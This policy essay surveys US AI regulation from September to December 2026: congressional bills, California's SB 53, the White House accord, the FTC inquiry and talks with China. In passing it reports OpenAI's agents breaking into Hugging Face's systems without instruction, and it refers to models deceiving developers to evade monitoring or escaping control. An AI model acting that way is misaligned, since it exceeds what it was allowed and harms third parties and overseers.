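They were right that Trump's position was unpopular. In AP-NORC's October poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. Reason magazine, which favors data centers, argued that voters had punished him and his party for supporting them. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) drew the same conclusion from the left. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats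 gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, which publicized the poll, has an interest in that result.

Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were "boosters", who favor rapid adoption of AI. This figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If nine in ten House Republicans were boosters, we would expect 13 or 14 of any 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the vote.

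The opposing argument is that Trump was unpopular on nearly everything else, and that a president whose party is losing over prices and corruption will lose seats whatever he thinks of AI. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a data center in their own area but still voted Republican. Democrats whose ads featured data centers tended to do worse than those whose ads did not. Reason magazine suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers by then, so a Democrat gained little by attacking them. Campaigns may also have used the issue most in districts that were hard to win. Democrats had not won the public's confidence on AI either, since few people in AP-NORC's poll thought either party had an advantage in handling it.

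The election was an even poorer test of Trump's rejection of a slowdown. Newsweek's scores for the two parties in Congress were close on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed clearly only on data centers. Voters who feared extinction therefore had no obvious party to choose, unlike those who feared higher electricity bills. Trump's enthusiasm for data centers probably lost Republicans some votes, though nobody has shown that it lost them either chamber. There is hardly any evidence that calling the danger from AI a hoax hurt them in November.

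## Congress and the push for AI legislation, September to December 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The two chambers had dozens of AI proposals before them, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

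Some of the toughest proposals had Republican support. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models. Companies that refused to comply would pay at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee that month as its latest action. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a bipartisan bill that would make AI companies build a "kill switch". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could then order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

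### Promises in September

In the days after Amodei's essay, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both called AI a priority, but neither said what a law should contain. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. But in December, the only leading bill with sponsors from both parties was a House bill.

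Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, was more specific than the party leaders. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" and compared AI to social media, where he thought lawmakers had failed by letting companies regulate themselves. He liked Amodei's proposal from the day before to put independent monitors inside AI companies, but wanted the law to require them everywhere. According to Hashim and colleagues, Barack Obama likewise wrote that voluntary standards from "a handful of tech companies won't be enough".

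On September 16 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders, in a letter that ARI (2026), or Americans for Responsible Innovation, published. The signatories asked for three things as a minimum:

- binding safety standards that the government sets, rather than the companies
- mandatory, independent audits of advanced models
- a federal law that states can go beyond

Some of the signatories, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, work mainly on AI risk. Others, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, are hard to fit into David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex". The letter is useful for judging the bills that followed because it predates their December versions.

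### The FRONTIER Act and the price of a national standard

The oldest of the leading bills, the Great American AI Act, began as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. It combined federal oversight of frontier labs with a three-year override of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The compromise was meant to give Democrats safety rules and Republicans the single national standard that Trump had wanted since 2025.

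In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. His worry is reasonable, since the states would lose their laws at once, while the federal protection would depend on how well a new office did its job.

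The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft's definitions with those in California's and New York's laws. The draft was broader in that a company could be responsible for a "critical safety incident" even if nobody was harmed. It would therefore have more easily covered something like the Hugging Face break-in, which injured no one. But the federal definition left out a situation the states had included, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this was a bad omission given what happened that summer.

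Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts of the draft on the Commerce Department. On July 23 they introduced the revised bill as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to Capitol Releases, the largest developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Smaller developers would have lighter duties. Policy Gradients noted that the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its release, which made the bill stronger than a disclosure law.

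The bill would still override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, though states would mostly keep control over how people use AI. Obernolte argued that companies needed "clear rules of the road". His Republican co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, responded to the worry about start-ups by saying the bill focused on a "handful of companies", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.

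Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another sponsor of the bill, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add language on containing AI systems. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) connected his proposal to the Hugging Face incident.

According to a notice from Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of a new version on November 19. This version would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says it would set no binding federal safety standards and describes it as the least prescriptive of the three serious bills then before Congress. It therefore meets the advocacy groups' demand on state law but not their demand for standards. Under a law like this, an auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, but has less basis for objecting if the promise was too weak.

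### California's law and the complaint against OpenAI

California already had a law of this kind, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million.

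A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and much less for the leading labs. By comparison, a company that ignored Hawley's proposed testing program for a year would owe at least $365 million. In California, bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, but a company rushing to release a model may accept both.

The watchdog complaint of September 14 concerned OpenAI's releases of its Astra models, according to the *Fortune* report that Kahn cited. OpenAI itself had worried about Astra's cybersecurity risks in August. The complaint does not establish that OpenAI violated SB 53. The law sets no standard for how dangerous a model may be, so the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, misled the public about it, or failed to publish or report something. This limits the law's reach, since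 OpenAI would have been harder to accuse if it had promised less.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argued that how California carries out SB 53 would affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Members of Congress will have a working model to copy if California takes complaints seriously, but if it doesn't, supporters of stronger bills can cite the state as proof that disclosure is not enough.

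### The bill Anthropic wanted

On October 16, five weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

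California's law uses similar numbers to define the risks that companies must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government could act. Officials would have had trouble meeting that test in June, when they withdrew two Anthropic models over doubts about their guardrails. This helps explain why *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The article also calls the draft much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

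Anthropic had a fair reason to want a clear threshold, since it had just spent months in court against officials who, as Judge Rita Lin found, had retaliated against it. But a rule could limit officials' discretion without making them wait until a disaster is imminent. AI companies could also pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would not prevent the problem Dave Karpf had raised with the example of Enron, because an auditor who wants the client's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

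An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft reflected "sensible policies" the company had been proposing since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill. The leak and backlash moved the company's public position in the right direction. When Amodei set out his legislative principles on November 30, he wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

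### The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a ban

Two stronger bills followed the midterm elections. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and had a discussion draft by early December. Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

Schiff had moved well beyond the monitors he praised in September. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing system, which would in effect write the administration's existing practice into law. But licensing releases would not by itself regulate models that a lab keeps for its own research.

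The SAFE AI Act would cover those models as well. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test a model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government standards, the commerce secretary could block them, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could probably have used such a rule to seek compensation from OpenAI, even though nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in.

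The bill's most important provision would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require labs to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This is the only one of the three bills that would address a slowdown directly, and it would also meet all of the advocacy groups' demands.

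Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a much more sweeping bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected that the ban would criminalize AI that already exists. If so, the bill would take away tools people now use. Its sponsors could narrow the list of traits, but the list would still have to cover dangerous systems before they become superintelligent, when they may look much like useful ones.

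In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also be hard to define. According to Hashim and colleagues, Anthropic said in September that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development, so Congress would have to decide how much of that work AI could lead before the ban applied.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Main requirement | Effect on the speed of development | Status in early December |
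|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | No superintelligent AI or "precursor" systems | Would impose a pause | Introduced in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government standards, with testing before internal use or release | Would let CAISI impose a slowdown | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Federal approval before release | Could delay releases, but sets no limit on development | Introduced December 3 |
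| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent evaluation, disclosure and incident reports | None, unless the government blocks a model | Summary published November 19 |

### Trump, the Republicans and the next Congress

None of these bills was likely to pass in 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will then control both chambers and choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much technology legislation.

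Democratic control will not be enough to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when every member votes, so dozens of House Republicans would have to defy him. Congressional leaders could attach safety rules to a spending or defense bill that he would be reluctant to veto, but they would first have to agree on the rules.

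Republican support for the leading bills shrank after Trump called the danger a hoax. Three Republicans had sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July. By early December the new version had no Republican sponsors, although Trahan said she was still talking with Obernolte. The revision itself may also have cost the bill Republican support, because it removed much of what the compromise had offered them. Obernolte, like Trump, had wanted uniform national rules. A Republican could have dropped out over state laws without sharing Trump's view of AI risk.

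Maloy's sponsorship of the SAFE AI Act supports this explanation. She joined a much tougher bill two months after Trump's posts, and one of her reasons, quoted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), was that it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Republicans disagree about whether states should regulate AI, which gives the bill's sponsors a way to win votes from people uninterested in arguments about extinction. Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran has also urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

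Trump could even like part of the MONITOR Act, because it would strengthen a power his officials already use. The act would appeal to companies mainly because it could replace an unpublished process with one whose rules they can read.

### Whether the bills would work

In September, Sacks told the labs that demanding their preferred rules as a condition of slowing down "will look like blackmail". He wrote that if they did not simply slow down, it would show that their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". When Amodei published his legislative principles at the end of November, Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, Axios reported. By then the election was over and the labs were still asking for regulation, so the election-season explanation no longer made sense.

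Anthropic's October draft supports Sacks's case better than anything he cited in September. It would have limited the government's power over the company and overridden some state laws. But the bills in Congress differ from that draft. The SAFE AI Act would prevent labs from choosing their own evaluators or writing their own standards, and would expose them to more of the liability that Sacks himself had recommended. Jacobs gave the sponsors' answer when she released the outline: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception."

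The bill's delayed start is a bigger weakness. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump signed it in January 2027, most of its rules would start in July 2028. AI policy can change a lot in that time. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Sponsors who think the danger is urgent should at least try to make the limits on automated research take effect sooner. They still have time to do so, since Beyer said they were seeking advice on the text.

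CAISI would need time to hire evaluators and write standards that survive a challenge in court. The delay would also leave the Trump administration only about six months to use most of the new powers, which may reassure people who remember how Pete Hegseth used his existing powers against Anthropic. But the delay would not protect labs from misuse of the emergency power, which is the easiest to abuse because officials can invoke it quickly. The sponsors promised "due process", and the details will matter a great deal to any company that has quarreled with the White House.

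The opposite danger is that officials would do nothing. All three bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. The SAFE AI Act would allow but not require CAISI to limit the speed of AI development, so a president who considers the danger from AI a hoax could sign the bill and leave that power unused. Congress could prevent this by writing a limit into the statute, such as the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed speed limit. A fixed number would be cruder than an expert's judgment and might soon be out of date, but it would be harder for a president to ignore.

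## What the administration did about AI after September 2026

Congress was not going to pass an AI safety law in 2026, so federal oversight that autumn depended on how Trump and his officials used the powers they already had. They did more than Trump's talk of a hoax suggested, though much of it was requests, investigations and unenforceable promises.

### The AI Force

On Saturday, September 19, Trump posted twice about AI on Truth Social. In one post he asked his followers to choose a new name for it: Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence or Supreme Intelligence. In the other he promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar, a job that had been vacant since March, Stan reported. He also promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and pointed to the existing justice system (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*).

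On October 4, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force," a task force of senior officials who already have other jobs. He modeled it on the Space Force, a military branch that Congress created in 2019, but it is much smaller. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent are also members.

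A president can set up a group like the Super Intelligence Force himself because it only coordinates people who already hold office. But it has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot order a company to do anything. Its members do have powers of their own. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies that deceive their customers, and Michael negotiates with AI suppliers for the Pentagon. None of the four leaders runs the Commerce Department, which took Anthropic's models off the market in June.

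Trump's announcement did not explain the force's powers, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. He told the force to keep America in the lead, protect Americans' interests, and consult consumers, religious organizations, AI companies and others. Its first meeting was in the news by October 16, when Christoph (2026) wrote in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* that it had to rein in AI without damaging the country's advantage. In early December Frances Townsend, who advised George W. Bush on homeland security, still called the force new and wrote about what it had "a chance" to do, in an essay featured in RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026). Her wording suggests that most of its work lay ahead.

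In an executive order of September 29, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order keeps the old legal definition for now and gives his science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The old definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to reach goals that people have set, so a program that recommends films is "super intelligence" in official usage. People who worry about AI use "superintelligence" to mean systems far beyond human ability, and officials who share that worry now need another word for them.

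### The White House accord

Trump signed that order 15 days after his "HOAX" post. The same day, he signed an agreement on AI safety with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang. The agreement committed each company to "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the text in detail.

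| Layer | Who is responsible | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking |
| Internal checks | A team inside the company | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
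| Board oversight | A committee of independent directors | Receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them |

This is close to how large companies already check their accounts. The most surprising part is the commitment on hacking, which covers models that get into technical systems "in unintended ways", as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Two weeks after mocking the idea of robots marching into cities, Trump put his name to a promise to stop AI from doing things its makers did not intend.

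The accord does nothing to slow AI development, however. Trump said that day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and rejected calls for guardrails (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", while Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

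Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" and that the technology had "very real risks". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law, which left room for Amodei's view.

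Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. OpenAI's conduct provided evidence for both sides that week. On Monday, September 28, it voluntarily halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-ins by its models. An internal team and a board committee are supposed to prevent that, but they can do so only if the executives listen to them.

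Clayton might go a step further and let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American stockbrokers' self-regulatory organization. But the law generally requires brokers to join that organization, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and the SEC approves its rules. Without such a law, an AI organization could not bind a company that chose to leave.

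The signatories would also need to be careful about antitrust law. They agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards 11 days after four consumers sued several of their companies over an alleged pact to slow down AI. A president's signature does not exempt companies from the Sherman Act. The accord covers only discussions of how to test a model, which are much safer legally than agreements on when to release it.

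### The talks with Xi

Xi Jinping visited Washington the week before the executives did. Bessent was due to meet Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng beforehand, and Altman and Huang were on the guest list for the state dinner, according to Hashim and colleagues. After the visit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

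Such a channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on nothing else. In July, Hugging Face found and reported an intrusion before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. If agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's computers in the same way, Washington might easily mistake it for an attack by the Chinese state. If Washington believed it, a quick message from Beijing could prevent retaliation.

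Trump did not sound eager to build on this. "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading," he said on September 29, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Being ahead is a better reason to be wary of limits on development than it is to avoid cooperating on accidents, for which it is a poor reason because accidents can hurt the leading country as easily as the one behind it.

In November, after discussing AI with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Two months earlier he had put the word "guardrails" in scornful quotation marks. He gave no details of the agreement. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made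 with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, Voice of America reported in November.

| When | What the two sides agreed | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| September | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The United States announced it after the summit |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" | Trump said so, without details |
| November | To keep AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
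| November | To involve humans in all military decisions made with AI | Bessent said so, but no written statement confirms it |

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it was only spoken, so China or a later American president could deny that the two countries had agreed to it.

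The agreement Bessent described also resembles Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare, one of the two limits over which Hegseth had broken with the company. Hegseth can say that he objected to a supplier imposing the limit, not to the limit itself, and that governments should settle such matters between themselves. That is consistent, but if Bessent was right that Trump and Xi had agreed to something similar, Anthropic's position looks much less like the work of a "radical left" company.

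Julian Gewirtz argued in Transformer in September that the United States would have to fix its own AI governance to persuade China to cooperate. The talks in Shenzhen did not test this argument, since neither side is known to have promised anything that would constrain its companies. But Gewirtz has a point, because Trump can offer Xi restraint by American labs only if he can make them comply, and the accord gives him no way to do that.

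### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC was tougher on the companies than the accord was. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported.

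The FTC was relying on an old and very general law against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not have to show that a company had broken an AI law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. It might be deceptive, for example, for a company to tell customers that it had tight control of its agents when its own staff had warned otherwise.

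The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can get an order that typically lasts 20 years and seek penalties if the company disobeys it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, so the FTC could have more influence over frontier AI than the Super Intelligence Force.

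The inquiry may also give the accord some legal force, because a company that publicly promises an outside audit and then skips it may be deceiving its customers. But as with California's law, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Anthropic's supporters had reason to suspect retaliation. A federal judge had already found that Trump and Hegseth had retaliated against the company, and on September 14 Trump had boasted of his "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI firms. Ferguson also helps lead a task force with Michael, who had called Amodei a liar. The FTC is supposed to be independent, so it is awkward that its chair answers to the White House about an industry his agency is investigating.

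But there is no direct evidence that the FTC's inquiry was retaliation, and there is some evidence against it. The inquiry began before Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, although after Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. It also covers OpenAI, which replaced Anthropic as a Pentagon supplier. OpenAI's agents had caused the summer's most serious incident, which any consumer protection agency might have investigated. In the Pentagon case, officials had put their complaints about Anthropic's speech in writing, and nothing comparable has emerged from the FTC. It would help to know whether Google and Musk's companies received demands as extensive as Anthropic's.

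### What officials said about Anthropic

Trump had softened toward Amodei by the end of September. The two were due to have dinner, and they then signed the accord together. Trump repeatedly praised the executives on the day of the signing. But Basu described Amodei as still a "MAGA bogeyman", and not everyone around the president had softened toward him.

After Amodei's essay of November 30, Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture he first made in October 2025, even though Amodei was now asking for rules that would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs.

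It is less clear whether officials kept attacking effective altruism. The best-documented official attacks, the Pentagon's slogans and the adviser's memo, all date from September, although the movement's leaders were still defending it in November and conservative columnists were still criticizing it in December. Even if the Pentagon did go quiet, that would not mean much, because it kept its supply-chain designation of Anthropic under the 2018 law while the company sought a rehearing. The designation did Anthropic more practical harm than the slogans did.

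### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to Digg's summary of the report, the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. Both companies' models had been finding weaknesses in encryption, which the companies had reported to the government.

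Anthropic and OpenAI responded in a joint statement on December 5. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause in the statement. That week, US officials also saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged organizations to switch to newer encryption faster, The Record reported.

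The NSA, part of an administration that had refused to slow AI down, was asking for a pause, while the two labs that had called for a slowdown did not announce one. Neither side was necessarily being inconsistent. The NSA wanted to stop one dangerous line of research, not AI development as a whole. The labs could argue that finding weaknesses early gives everyone time to repair them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Trump made the same argument about China, but for AI as a whole.

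The NSA also has mixed interests, because it both protects American secrets and breaks other countries' codes. It can benefit from a weakness that only it and a few researchers know about. In the early 1980s it persuaded some American cryptographers to send it their papers for voluntary review before publication. The 2026 request was apparently voluntary as well, but Anthropic had reason to take it seriously because the NSA belongs to the department that had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the government had shown in June that it could take a model off the market without a new law.

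### Oversight or discretion

These events support two readings of the administration's policy. The first is that Trump's officials were moving toward oversight of AI while he kept denouncing the people who had asked for it. They had got six companies to promise outside audits, opened an inquiry into safety incidents and begun talking to China about accidents. The NSA's request shows that at least one agency considered an AI capability dangerous enough to want work on it stopped. Trump himself went from "HOAX" to "joint guardrails" in about two months, and the accord he signed anticipates legislation.

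On the other reading, officials kept the power to act case by case and opposed rules that would apply to everyone. Vance said the administration preferred cooperation to regulation, and Sacks rejected Amodei's bill principles within days. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how it tests new models. The accord has no legal penalties of its own, no statute authorizes the task force, and Trump has not said what the guardrails are.

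The second reading fits better. A government moving toward general rules tells companies in advance what they must do, and by early December the Trump administration had told them very little. The FTC's inquiry is the main exception, because it relies on consumer protection law, which applies to every company, and courts can review how the agency uses it. But that law was written long before frontier AI, and the inquiry deals with what companies have already done or claimed.

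Officials can defend this approach. AI changes faster than regulations do, and a badly drafted rule might stop useful research while missing the next danger. In June the Commerce Department could act within days because it did not have to wait for a statute. But the same flexibility lets officials treat a company well or badly for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had no single set of rules to consult about what the government wanted from it. Between late September and early December, it lost an appeal against the Pentagon, signed an accord with the president, received demands for its executives' testimony and was asked to stop some of its research.
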